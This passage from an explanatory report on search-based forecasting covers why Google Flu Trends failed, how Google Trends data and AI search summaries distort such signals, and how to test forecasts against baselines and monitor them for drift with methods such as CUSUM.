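| Query | 2008/09 | 2009/10 | 2010/11 | 2011/12 |
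|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | −0.03 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| H1N1 | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Bird flu | −0.14 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Fever | −0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Tamiflu | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The query "H1N1" had a high correlation in the pandemic season and a lower one afterwards. Only "Tamiflu", the query that had raised the false alarm in Egypt, had a correlation above 0.7 two seasons running. Some of the jumps may be chance, because the series for "H1N1" and "bird flu" were monthly and so had only about 12 points per season. Results were generally better in later seasons, possibly because the list of queries favours recent vocabulary. Cho and colleagues drew it up partly by asking 100 emergency-room patients, after the 2011/12 season, which words they had used. They also suggest that smartphones and the experience of the pandemic had changed how Koreans searched.

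COVID-19 disrupted the relation between Google searches and tuberculosis cases in Indonesia, but the correlations became stronger and more consistent after 2021, according to *Public Search Behavior and Tuberculosis Cases in Indonesia 2019-2023*. Everyday terms such as "flek paru" were more informative than medical ones.

### Elections and share prices

Some search-based forecasts fail without any change in behaviour because the search data never reliably predicted the outcome. Researchers at Wellesley College tested Google Trends as a predictor of the US congressional elections of 2008 and 2010. In highly contested races with data for both candidates, it predicted the winner 33.3% of the time in 2008 and 39% in 2010, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People may look up a candidate because of a scandal as easily as out of support, so there is little reason to expect the more searched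 candidate to win.

In 2013 Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and H. Eugene Stanley reported that increases in searches for financial terms tended to come before large stock market losses. Damien Challet's group then applied the same method to words that had nothing to do with finance, including diseases, car brands and computer games. These "predicted" the market equally well, and "bone cancer" and "Moon Patrol" (an old arcade game) beat the original terms. Like the basketball searches that nearly got into GFT, these terms matched the data by coincidence. When a signal like this stops working, there is no point looking for an event that changed people's behaviour.

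### Signals that held up

In several countries, searches for "loss of smell" rose one to three weeks before reported COVID-19 cases did, but some researchers found that they rose at the same time as cases or later, especially once heavy media coverage had made the symptom well known. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, point out that both findings can be right. An infected person may lose their sense of smell, search, get tested and only then appear in the case count. But a rise in cases can also lead to news stories, which prompt healthy people to search.

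One week's cases already predict the next week's fairly well, so a correlation between searches and cases doesn't show whether adding searches would improve a forecast. Velichko and Mahmoud therefore made each forecast twice, once from the previous 14 days of the target alone and once with the searches added. They used 400-day windows, fitting on the first 60% of each window and testing on the rest, for forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead. Adding "loss of smell" reduced the error in forecasts of reported cases by about 9.9% on average. Adding "covid test" did not make forecasts of the share of positive tests more accurate. People look for a test for many reasons, such as travel or a cautious employer, whereas few healthy people search for a lost sense of smell unless they have seen it in the news.

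A 9.9% gain is useful but modest. The windows also overlap almost entirely, so a long run of good ones is weaker evidence than it looks.

A survey in England allowed a more direct check. From November 2023 to March 2024, the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for National Statistics asked a random sample of households about their symptoms, including people who had not seen a doctor. Asplin, Fyles and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence*, used the answers of 111,752 participants to estimate how many people developed each symptom each day. They then compared the growth rate of this number with that of Google searches for the symptom.

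For sore throat, the correlation between searches and the survey was 0.81 at the best-fitting time lag. For shortness of breath it was only 0.25, and searches generally rose all winter while the survey showed a peak in late December. Agreement also varied with age. For fever, the correlation was highest among those aged 3 to 17, at 0.84.

The searches came after the start of symptoms, by 3 days for fever, 4 for sore throat, 9 for loss of smell and 12 for shortness of breath. People may wait a few days before looking up a symptom. Asplin and colleagues also suspect that their method dated the start of symptoms too early, because it put the average duration of a fever at nine days or more, when one to five is normal. Searches made some days after the first symptom can still come before the official case count, which would fit the earlier findings on loss of smell.

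Hansen predicted uptake of two vaccines in Denmark's national programme more accurately from web searches than from past uptake. For antibiotic use, predictions from searches were about as accurate as those from past use. In economics, Simeon Vosen and Torsten Schmidt found in 2011 that a Google-based indicator of consumer spending beat survey-based ones in almost all their forecasting experiments.

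These cases differ from GFT in several ways. A parent who reads about a vaccine, or a shopper who looks up a washing machine, is often taking a step towards the event the forecaster wants to predict. Hansen took the vaccine queries from reference texts on the subject, which makes seasonal coincidences less likely than selecting queries from millions of search strings. Asplin and colleagues fitted no model that could go out of date, and checked only whether searches and symptoms rose and fell together, which is easier than getting the level right.

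They may also have had an easier winter to predict. By 2023 people were familiar with the symptoms of COVID-19, so the study doesn't show how the same searches would behave in a new scare. Nearly all this evidence of success is also retrospective. The researchers already had the later data when they designed their tests, whereas Google's engineers had to publish before the CDC did. Hansen similarly says that only long periods of use can show how robust the Danish predictions are.

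### Changes in how Google produces its data

Google heavily processes the Google Trends series that all these studies treat as records of what people searched for. According to Google's description of the tool, it takes a sample of searches, removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period, and divides each term's count by the total number of searches for the region and period. It also reports rare terms as zero and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. Some automated searches may remain, because removing them would show the people behind them that Google had noticed.

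The random fluctuations have misled people. AAP FactCheck's *Bondi attacker search data is static not a conspiracy* deals with a Google Trends graph for the name of an attacker at Bondi in Sydney. Almost nobody normally searches for the name, so the scaling magnified tiny variations into spikes that looked like evidence of a conspiracy. Google told the fact-checkers that spikes in such rare terms may not reflect any searches.

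The larger danger for a forecaster is a change in how the data are processed. In 2022 Google emailed users of Google Health Trends, a restricted version of the tool for researchers, to announce a "more comprehensive sample" of searches. The change took effect on 18 July and also replaced the data back to 1 January. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, had downloaded weekly figures for 421 topics in 30 countries in June for a different project, and downloaded them again four days after the change. The median correlation between the old and new versions of a series was about 0.96 for 2019, 2020 and 2021, but only 0.262 for the first months of 2022.

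That comparison covers only about 20 weeks of 2022, and a short series with no full seasonal cycle tends to give a lower correlation, so 0.262 may overstate the change. The direction of the change is clearer, because most of the unexpected differences were increases, and in the United States 95% of them occurred in 2022. In a model fitted to the old data, these increases would have looked like a sudden growth of interest in many topics at once, although nobody had changed how they searched.

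Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, list changes Google has acknowledged to its data collection and location methods in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and suspect another in early 2024. The number of zeros in their flu-related data rose by 40% at the start of that year. For "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros more than doubled between a download in February and one in April.

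They then tested how much the poor data quality affected forecasts of US hospital admissions for flu. Adding the raw search data made the forecasts worse. The researchers next combined similar queries so that fewer fell below the privacy threshold, smoothed the noise using only data from before each forecast, and removed long-term trends. The cleaned data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at state level, compared with using no search data. The searches therefore still contained a good deal of information about flu, and much of the problem was in the published version of the data.

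Wikipedia's public page-view counts are an alternative to Google Trends that avoids its sampling and scaling. *Infodemiology of West Nile Virus in Greece, 2024–2025* found that page views followed official surveillance more steadily than Google Trends, which showed searches in only a few weeks of the year. But the page views gave no advance warning, and they don't show how many of the readers were in Greece. They also depend on search engines to send readers to Wikipedia.

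### What chatbots and AI summaries have changed so far

Google added AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the list of links, to ordinary US searches in May 2024. Most of the European Union did not get them until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the delay to measure how the summaries affected traffic to Wikipedia. They counted monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, from December 2023 to December 2024.

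After Google introduced AI Overviews, average visits fell by 15.7% for the English articles and 10.8% for the German ones. Germany had no AI Overviews by default, so something else, perhaps partly the season, accounts for the German fall. English visits were at 84.3% of their old level, which is 5.45% lower than the 89.2% expected if they had fallen in the same proportion as German visits. The same comparison with French articles gives a shortfall of 4.82%.

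The researchers' current estimate is much smaller than the 15% that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites from their earlier work. It averages over all readers of English Wikipedia, and only about 40% of the site's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on searches that showed a summary was probably larger. Anyone who uses page views to estimate how common an illness is now has to allow for a loss of this kind, but attributing the whole 15.7% to AI Overviews would overstate their effect almost threefold.

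Clicks in general have become rarer. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. This affects indices built on visits more than those built on search counts, because a search without a click still counts as a search.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) followed 45,386 US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household began using ChatGPT, its weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly and then fell. Between 20 and 30 weeks after adoption, searches were down by about 39% of their earlier average, relative to households that had not yet started using ChatGPT.

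Households choose when to start using a chatbot, and may do so when their need for search is changing anyway. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing OpenAI chose, the opening of ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on 5 February 2025. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account used it more afterwards, but their conventional searches showed no detectable overall change compared with those of Google Gemini users. Searches fell by 35.8% among the households that had searched least before. The estimate for heavier searchers was positive but too imprecise to show a change.

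The effect on national search counts was probably small at the time. At its peak in the study, ChatGPT reached about 7.9% of active households. If all of those households had cut their searches by 39%, and they had previously searched as much as everyone else, the total would have fallen by about 3%. ChatGPT use has grown a great deal since. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 report by OpenAI that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

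Google gives a more positive account of the trend in a report on AI Mode, its conversational form of search. It states that people are searching more than ever and that AI Mode has passed one billion monthly users. Both accounts can be true, since total searches can grow while some households search less. Google Trends excludes the searches that AI Mode runs on its own in the background, but it apparently includes the questions people type into AI Mode, because the report uses Google Trends for its query data.

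### What researchers expect

None of these measurements gives the error in an estimate of illness. *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic* found that searches for supposed cures closely followed news coverage. It also raises the possibility that AI answers will change what search interest reflects and weaken its connection to the news. That could make flu estimates more accurate if curious people moved to chatbots while sick people kept searching, but less accurate if sick people moved first.

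A decline in searches harms an index like Google Trends mainly when some topics lose more searches than others. The index divides by total searches, so if flu searches and all other searches both fall by a tenth, flu's share is unchanged. There are signs that the change is uneven. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) ran the same kinds of query in 2024 and 2025 and found that the proportion of COVID-19 queries that Google answered with AI rose from 1% to over 66%. Those queries still enter the count, but a person who gets a full answer at once may not make the follow-up searches that people used to make.

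People may also change how they word their searches. GFT counted exact search strings, so a model like GFT's would no longer count someone who once typed "flu symptoms" and now types a full question about their aching child. Google Trends counts any search that contains the chosen words, so it would miss fewer of these reworded searches.

The earlier worked example illustrates how large the error could be. If all searches fall by 3% and flu searches fall by 10%, the share of flu searches falls by about 7%, from 1.09% to 1.01%. The old line then gives an estimate of 1.73% instead of 2%, which is 13% too low. The error is nearly twice the fall in the signal because almost half of the original signal came from people who were not ill, and the fitted line still subtracts the original amount for their searches.

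## Testing a usage-based forecast before relying on it

Google's engineers tested Google Flu Trends before releasing it and got good results, but within six months of the launch the model missed nearly all of the spring wave of swine flu. A forecaster can run several harder tests, most of them before anyone relies on the estimates. The order of the tests matters, because a poor choice of reference data or search terms undermines every later test.

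### Choosing the reference data

In laboratory tests of people with influenza-like illness (ILI) during the flu season, between 20% and 70% tested positive for influenza, depending on the study. The CDC's ILI figures therefore differ from the number of flu infections, and the forecaster has to decide which to estimate.

Google fitted its model to the figures for influenza-like illness (ILI). *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) tested the model against a second set of reference data, the share of flu tests that came back positive at about 140 US laboratories. The comparison covered 166 weeks from the flu seasons of 2003–04 to 2007–08.

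| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GFT and the CDC's ILI figures | 0.94 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| ILI figures and laboratory-confirmed flu | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| GFT and laboratory-confirmed flu | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.79 |

GFT matched the clinic figures closely, with a correlation of 0.94, but it was a worse guide to the virus than they were. Some loss was inevitable because the clinic figures were themselves an imperfect measure of the virus, with a correlation of 0.85 with laboratory results. If GFT's departures from the clinic figures had been unrelated to the laboratory results, its correlation with those results would have been about 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.80. The actual correlation was a little lower, which suggests that when searches and clinic visits disagreed, the searches tended to be the less accurate guide to the virus.

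Most of the disagreement came in unusual seasons. In 2004–05, GFT and the ILI figures both had a correlation of 0.94 with the laboratory results, and in 2007–08 their correlations were nearly equal again. In 2003–04, when flu came early, killed many children and received heavy news coverage, the correlation was 0.67 for GFT and 0.84 for the ILI figures. About three quarters of the 166 weeks fall in the period to which Google had fitted its model, so the comparison is only partly a test on new data.

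Laboratory results also contain errors, because they depend on which patients doctors decide to test, and a frightening season can change those decisions too. Priedhorsky and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a model against more than one set of reference data. Surveys that test a population's blood for antibodies come closest to the true number of infections, but only in retrospect.

The purpose of the forecast should determine which reference data matter most. To plan staffing, a hospital needs to know how many patients will come, whichever virus they have, so figures for influenza-like illness (ILI) work well. An official deciding how much antiviral medicine to distribute needs to know about influenza specifically.

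### Choosing signals for a reason

Anyone who compares enough series with the reference data will find some that match by chance. Suppose 50 million series of random noise are each compared with 128 weeks of flu figures, the amount Google had for each region. If the weeks were independent of one another, the best match would have a correlation of about 0.46, which is too weak to be mistaken for a good predictor.

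But the weeks are not independent, because flu activity in one week is usually close to the previous week's, and Google's 128 weeks covered only four winters. They carry as much information as some smaller number of independent observations, which is hard to estimate but well below 128. If that number were ten, the best of the 50 million useless series would have a correlation of about 0.99. A few hundred weeks of reference data therefore cannot reliably separate useful candidates from useless ones when there are millions to choose from.

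Searches for high-school basketball correlate with flu because both peak in winter. A basketball query would pass a test on any number of ordinary flu seasons and fail only when flu arrived at an unusual time of year, as it did in the spring of 2009. Collecting more data removes chance correlations, but someone has to exclude the seasonal ones by asking why a sick person would make the search.

In *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019) counted how many of GFT's 100 highest-scoring queries lacked a good reason of this kind. Besides the 19 unrelated queries that Google's cut-off kept out of the model, they found 14 that were only weakly related to flu, such as searches about antibiotics. Six of those 14 were among the 45 queries the model used.

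Priedhorsky's team had proposed *deceptiveness*, the share of a signal that is noise, to put a number on this risk. For a given query in a given week it is

g = (|δ| + |ε|) / (|u| + |δ| + |ε|)

As before, u is the searches prompted by infection, δ is those made for other reasons, and ε is chance variation. A query's overall score is its highest weekly deceptiveness. In the running example, deceptiveness was 45% when 2% of people were ill. In a summer week when 0.2% are ill, they contribute 0.06 percentage points to the signal and everyone else contributes about 0.50, so deceptiveness is 89%, which becomes the query's score for the year.

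The measure is arguably too strict in one respect, because a steady background of searches by healthy people raises deceptiveness as much as a fluctuating one. A steady background does little harm, since the model's constant term absorbs it.

Nobody can observe deceptiveness directly, so the researchers in the 2019 experiment substituted the distance between a query's subject and influenza in Wikipedia's category tree. They took the article "Influenza" and the 572 articles it links to, and turned each title into a search query. They then counted how many levels they had to climb from "Influenza" to reach a category that also contains the other article. The distance is 2 for "Infection" and at most 7 for any article.

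They used these distances in a modified ridge regression. Ordinary ridge regression discourages large weights by choosing the weights β that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ·Σβᵢ², which treats all queries alike. The modified version uses the penalty λ·Σκᵢβᵢ², with a larger κ for a more deceptive query, so such a query gets a large weight only if it greatly improves the fit. The team fitted models to between one and three seasons of ILI figures and ran them unchanged on the next two seasons.

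With good information about deceptiveness, the median root mean squared error in the last season was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for ordinary ridge regression. Most of the gain came from artificial series whose deceptiveness the researchers knew because they had built them. For real data on Google search topics, the typical improvement was only about 6%. When the deceptiveness scores were 40% or even 100% random, the median error was 0.41, still better than ordinary ridge regression. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the weaker overall penalty, since κ was never above 1.

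A query's connection with the subject is not enough reason to trust it. The same paper describes five searches about contagion, including "flu contagious" and "how long are you contagious". Simple models built on them fitted the three seasons from 2011 to 2014 well, then severely overestimated the peaks of the next two. All five searches are plainly about illness, and a human reviewer would probably have approved them. It helps to ask who else might make each candidate search and whether their number could change.

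### Testing on weeks that had not happened yet

A model's fit to past data is weak evidence of how accurate its later forecasts will be. Google Flu Trends' national R² was 0.91 in the years used for fitting and 0.64 afterwards, and Olson and colleagues found a much steeper fall in the mid-Atlantic states, from 0.79 to 0.27.

Testing a model on weeks held back from the fitting, as Google did when it selected queries, is better than measuring fit alone. But the held-back weeks came from the same winters as the rest, with the same search engine and much the same search habits. A model can pass such a test by learning patterns peculiar to those years. A test of how well the model predicts the future has to use weeks that come after the forecaster has finalised it.

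To test a forecast, the forecaster freezes the list of queries and the fitting procedure, then saves each estimate with its date before the reference figure appears. They should also save that day's version of the inputs, because both Google and the CDC revise past data. A test reconstructed later from revised data can include information that nobody had at the time. If the forecaster plans to refit the model regularly once it is in use, they should refit it on the same schedule during the test.

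The drawback is that a year of waiting covers only one flu season, which may be an ordinary one, as it was in GFT's 42-week test.

Simulation can fill part of this gap. Priedhorsky and colleagues argue that no model should be judged on real data alone, because the true number of infections is known only in a simulated outbreak. For the 2019 experiment, they built 500 artificial signals by adding noise to real ILI figures. The noise included short bursts of media interest, slow drift and yearly cycles, and some of these patterns changed only after the fitting period ended. A forecaster can test a proposed model in the same way before an epidemic. In the running example, the test would show that doubling *b* produces an overestimate of 83%.

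### Measuring the level as well as the correlation

In 2012–13, Google Flu Trends had a national R² of 0.90, but its estimate of excess illness was 2.68 times too high. Both figures can be right because the correlation formula subtracts each series' average and divides by its spread. An estimate equal to c + d × (true value) therefore has a correlation of exactly 1 with the true value, for any c and any positive d.

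A made-up five-week epidemic shows how misleading this can be. All figures except the correlations are percentages of doctor visits or percentage points.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | | |
| Model A | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
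| Model C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Model A doubles every value, much as Google Flu Trends (GFT) did at its worst in 2012–13. Model B's forecasts barely change, like GFT's in the spring of 2009. Both correlate perfectly with the actual values, so ranking the models by correlation would put Model C last, although it's the only one a health department could use.

Plotting the estimates against the reference data and measuring the slope reveals both faults. A good model has a slope near 1 and an intercept near zero. Model A has a slope of 2 and Model B a slope of 0.1. Olson and colleagues found a national slope of 1.91 for GFT in 2012–13, and slopes of 0.11 for the mid-Atlantic states and 0.05 for New York City in the spring of 2009.

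The mean absolute error (MAE) is a good default because it combines all of a forecast's errors into one number in the units of the target. But an average over a whole year gives most of its weight to quiet weeks and can hide large errors at other times, so the forecaster should also report errors around the peak and in the first weeks of an epidemic.

### Comparing with a baseline

To judge an MAE of 0.4 percentage points, one needs to know how accurate a forecast could have been without the search data. For flu, the obvious baseline is the CDC's recent figures. In 2014 Lazer and colleagues compared GFT with a model that used only older CDC data and the time of year. Outside the period used for fitting, the MAE was 0.486 for GFT and 0.311 for the model using lagged CDC data. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave better estimates than GFT.

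*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) used a still simpler baseline, the *recency heuristic*, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. It has no parameters to fit. From 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015, almost the whole lifetime of GFT, the heuristic's MAE was 0.20 percentage points and GFT's was 0.38. The heuristic was more accurate than GFT in most weeks in all ten US surveillance regions.

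In the four weeks from 30 December 2012, repeating the CDC's figure for the previous week would have missed by an average of 0.56 points, while Google Flu Trends missed by an average of 5.2.

The timing of the comparison is reasonably fair. The CDC publishes a week's figure on the Friday of the following week, so the heuristic's prediction for the current week is ready that day. GFT completed its estimate on Saturday. Earlier in the week, GFT had an advantage because it updated daily, while the newest CDC figure was a week older.

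The main comparison is also unfair to GFT because it gives the baseline final CDC figures that were not yet available when the forecast would have been made. The CDC's first figure for a week is provisional, and the final one takes at least two or three weeks and sometimes months. Suppose the CDC first reports 3.0% for last week and later corrects this to 3.6%, and the true figure for this week is 3.9%. Tested with the corrected figure, the heuristic predicts 3.6% and misses by 0.3 points. Someone who used it at the time would have predicted 3.0% and missed by 0.9 points.

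Kandula and Shaman pointed out this flaw in earlier studies, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran their analysis for the weeks that had first-published figures.

| Method | MAE, final CDC figures | MAE, weeks with first-published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's figure, refitted weekly | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GFT | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Repeat the figure from a year earlier | 0.73 | not reported |

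The heuristic was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin. The columns don't cover the same weeks, because first-published figures are missing for several summers. Errors are usually small in summer, so part of the increase from 0.20 to 0.27 probably comes from the missing weeks.

The last row shows how an easy baseline can mislead. Flu seasons differ so much that last year's figure is a poor forecast for this year, and GFT easily beats it. If Google had chosen that comparison, GFT would have looked successful for as long as it ran.

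Kandula and Shaman's own results are more favourable to GFT. They compared its estimates for the newest week with estimates from first-published CDC data alone, across the country and its ten regions. Leaving out 2012–13, the mean squared error was 0.382 for GFT and 0.301 for the CDC-based estimates, which makes GFT's typical error about 13% larger. GFT did better in 2014–15, with 0.342 against 0.420, but far worse in 2012–13, with 5.753 against 0.431. How GFT compares overall therefore depends almost entirely on whether 2012–13 is included, and a user could not have known in advance that it would be GFT's worst season.

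A signal that predicts less accurately than the baseline can still contain information that the baseline lacks. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* tested this by adding GFT to a constantly updated model of past flu levels, which reduced the MAE on new data by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how many past weeks the model used. The forecaster should therefore compare the signal with the baseline, and also compare the baseline with and without the signal.

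The best alternative may also be another data source. New York City's health department collects data on emergency-department visits daily, with a delay of about one day. GFT had the same delay, so it was no faster in a city where its errors were among the worst.

### Whether simple rules are better

Katsikopoulos and colleagues argue more broadly that complex models do well in stable conditions, such as chess or face recognition, while simple rules do better when the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. They call this the unstable-world principle.

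Their explanation rests on two sources of error. *Bias* is the error that remains when one averages a model's predictions over many possible training sets. *Variance* is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. Adding parameters usually lowers bias and raises variance. The recency heuristic has no parameters to estimate, so it has no variance of this kind, and it predicts more accurately than a rival model if its bias isn't much larger. Old seasons and healthy people's searches also have no effect on its predictions. For broader evidence, they cite Green and Armstrong's review of 97 comparisons, in which complex methods had errors 27% larger on average than simple ones.

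The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several commentaries. The commentators all agreed that complex models should be tested against simple baselines, but they disagreed about what Google Flu Trends' loss to one shows.

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that the heuristic of repeating last week's value won because it adapts, and that its simplicity had little to do with it. Always predicting the long-run average is at least as simple and usually useless. If the flu figure varies around a steady average with a typical deviation of 0.3 points, predicting the average gives a typical error of 0.3, while the heuristic gives 0.42 because it adds last week's random deviation to this week's. But if the average jumps by one point and the forecaster doesn't notice, predicting the old average is wrong by about a point every week,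 while the heuristic makes that error only once. Castle claims that builders of large models can give them the same ability to adapt.

She also thinks the heuristic leaves out useful information. Jurgen Doornik found that the time of year matters greatly for flu, and that an unusually high level around Thanksgiving, when flu is normally low, points to a bad winter. Including searches for "cough" and "high fever" also improved the estimates. During exponential growth, the heuristic always lags. If cases double every week, its prediction is half the true figure each time.

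Castle argues that overfitting comes from lax selection and that a large number of candidates need not cause it. With 10,000 irrelevant candidates and a significance level of 0.0001, a forecaster would keep only one of them on average. By the same arithmetic, Google's 50 million candidates would have needed a level of 0.00000002. Setting the level this way screens out chance matches, provided the significance test accounts for the dependence between weeks. It would not remove basketball searches, because their correlation with flu is real and would pass even a strict threshold.

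In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that the evidence comes from a single time series, though the regional results partly answer that. Their stronger objection is that the study tested only single-number predictions. A hospital deciding how many beds to keep free needs to know how likely a figure of 8% is, as well as the best guess. They also doubt that bias and variance fully explain how well a model predicts, since some very large models fit their training data exactly and still predict well. They point to flu forecasts that combine several models and have consistently beaten simple baselines.

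In *Commentary on “Transparent modeling of influenza incidence”*, Moss asks what the forecast is for. A prediction for the current week comes too late for most preparations. Officials may also want to know what would happen if most people wore masks, which they cannot learn by repeating last week's figure. They can estimate it with models of how infection passes from person to person, although these are hard to fit. Moss accepts last week's figure as a baseline forecast, and agrees that nobody should base a decision that needs justifying on a model they cannot explain.

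In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), the original team of Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues denies having claimed that simple rules always win. They write that the task is to find out which models suit which conditions, and they cite Castle's analysis of a sudden jump as an example. They are less persuaded by her remedy for overfitting, because she gave no evidence that it works in practice and because reducing 50 million queries to 45 did not prevent GFT's failure. They think neither strict selection nor combining models protects against an unexpected shock.

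They also tested whether following the trend would help, using the formula

prediction = last week + a × (last week − the week before)

With a = 0 the rule is the original heuristic, and with a = 1 it assumes that the latest change will repeat in full. Over the same eight years, every value of a between 0 and 1 gave an MAE between 0.172 and 0.198. The best value reduced the error by about 13%, so there was little to gain from a more elaborate rule of this type.

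Castle seems to have the better explanation of why GFT did worse than the heuristic. The heuristic used a new CDC figure every week, while GFT ran without any during the season until its last year. That difference alone could account for the result, whatever the number of parameters. The regression in the table supports this explanation, since it had two parameters, used the same weekly figures and did about as well as the heuristic. But Gigerenzer's group is right about the practical rule, because repeating last week's figure takes no effort, and Google ran a model that did worse for most of eight years.

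The baseline of repeating the last official figure is harder to beat when the reference data has a short delay. For US flu, the last figure is recent enough to be close to the truth. German vaccination coverage data has a five-year delay, so the baseline would be much weaker, and even a rough usage signal might beat it.

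## Detecting that the signal no longer means what it did

A forecast can pass every test before release and still fail later, so the forecaster has to keep comparing its estimates with the reference data as they arrive. For US flu, this allows one new comparison a week, with a figure that is already a week or two old. Where reference data are slower or scarcer, the forecaster may have to collect some direct measurements.

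### Plotting estimates against late figures

The simplest check is to plot the ratio of each estimate to the official figure, and the difference between them. Each plot shows changes that the other can hide. In the flu example, a change in sick people's searches shifts the estimate by a constant proportion, which is clear in the ratio plot but makes too small a difference to notice in summer. A change in healthy people's searches adds a nearly constant amount, which is clearest in the difference plot.

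Google's engineers looked at the absolute difference between Google Flu Trends' estimates and reported flu levels, which hid large relative errors in the mild 2011–12 season. Plotting the ratio of the two would have shown the problem a year before the press reported it.

Outside researchers compared Google Flu Trends (GFT) with CDC data during the bad season itself. In *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2013) predicted when flu would peak in US cities from GFT's estimates multiplied by the share of flu tests that came back positive. By 11 January 2013, several of their predicted peaks, including those for Chicago, Dallas and Houston, had turned out too early. GFT was one suspected cause, so they plotted its estimates against the CDC's for each US region from October to the end of December.

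When Google Flu Trends (GFT) estimates are plotted against the CDC's figures, the points lie on a diagonal line if the two sources agree. Early in the season, the points lay on that line in five of the ten regions. In three others, they ran parallel to the line but above it, meaning that GFT was too high by a constant amount. During December, as news coverage of flu increased, GFT's overestimate grew in three regions, but the ratio of its estimate to the CDC's figure did not change much.

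The original version of the paper showed a much worse drift because the researchers had mistaken the CDC's raw counts of ILI patients for rates per 100,000 visits. When an estimate and the reference data diverge, it is worth checking the comparison before blaming the model.

Their plots also ended with the week beginning 23 December, just before GFT's overestimate more than quadrupled in two weeks. Anyone who kept the ratio plot up to date would have seen the jump by 18 January, when the CDC's figure for the week of 6 January was due.

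Official figures can be consistently too high or too low when first published. Shaman and colleagues compared the first published share of positive flu tests with the figure published a week later, for nine regions of the country over six weeks. The share rose in 46 of the 54 cases. In the Northeast, one week's figure went from 28% to 50%. A good estimate will look too high next to first figures like these, so the forecaster should compare today's gap between the estimate and the official figure with past gaps measured against first-published figures, not revised ones.

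### Runs of errors and autocorrelation

A plot can show a run of overestimates, but judging whether the run is too long requires calculating how likely it is to occur by chance. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and each error is independent of the others, the probability of ten overestimates in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability of ten errors in a row in the same direction is 1 in 512. Weekly checks give such a run many chances to appear, so the probability of at least one run of ten overestimates over 52 weeks is about 2%.

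Weekly errors may well not be independent, because whatever caused last week's error, such as a school holiday or a long-running news story, is often still there this week. If each error has an 80% chance of having the same sign as the one before, the probability of ten overestimates in a row is 0.5 × 0.8⁹ = 6.7%, or about 1 in 15. At 90% it is about 1 in 5, so a run of ten is very little evidence that the signal has changed.

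The forecaster can estimate this persistence from the errors made during prospective testing. GFT overestimated in 100 of 108 weeks, which would be extreme even if each week's error had an 80% chance of having the same sign as the previous week's. The 108 weeks would then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and 100 overestimates would still be more than four standard deviations above the expected 54.

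Statisticians usually measure persistence with *autocorrelation*, the correlation between each week's error and the previous week's. If *n* errors are independent, their autocorrelation should fall within about ±2/√n of zero 95% of the time. For 30 weeks, that range is ±0.37. Lazer and colleagues tested the first 30 weeks after Google's 2013 revision and found significant autocorrelation in the errors for the country and for nine of the ten regions.

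Such a result means that last week's error helps to predict this week's, so the forecast doesn't use all the available information. The result doesn't show when the problem began, because the errors may have been autocorrelated from the start. The test also misses constant bias. It subtracts the average error first, so if a forecast is always about a point too high, with independent noise around that, its errors have an autocorrelation near zero. Counting the overestimates would quickly reveal the bias.

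### The cumulative-sum chart

A monitor that runs alongside the forecast should update after each new figure and raise an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. The classic method is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and which factories use to detect when a process has moved off target. The chart keeps a running total of deviations. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, explains that a small, persistent shift shows up much faster in this total than in separate checks of each value.

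For a forecast, the steps are as follows.

1. Divide each error by the standard deviation of the errors from the period when the forecast was working. Call the result y. (If the average error in that period wasn't zero, subtract it first.)
2. Subtract an allowance k, usually half the size of the shift one wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5.
3. Add the result to the running total, but never let the total fall below zero: C = max(0, previous C + y − k).
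4. Raise an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h, often 5.

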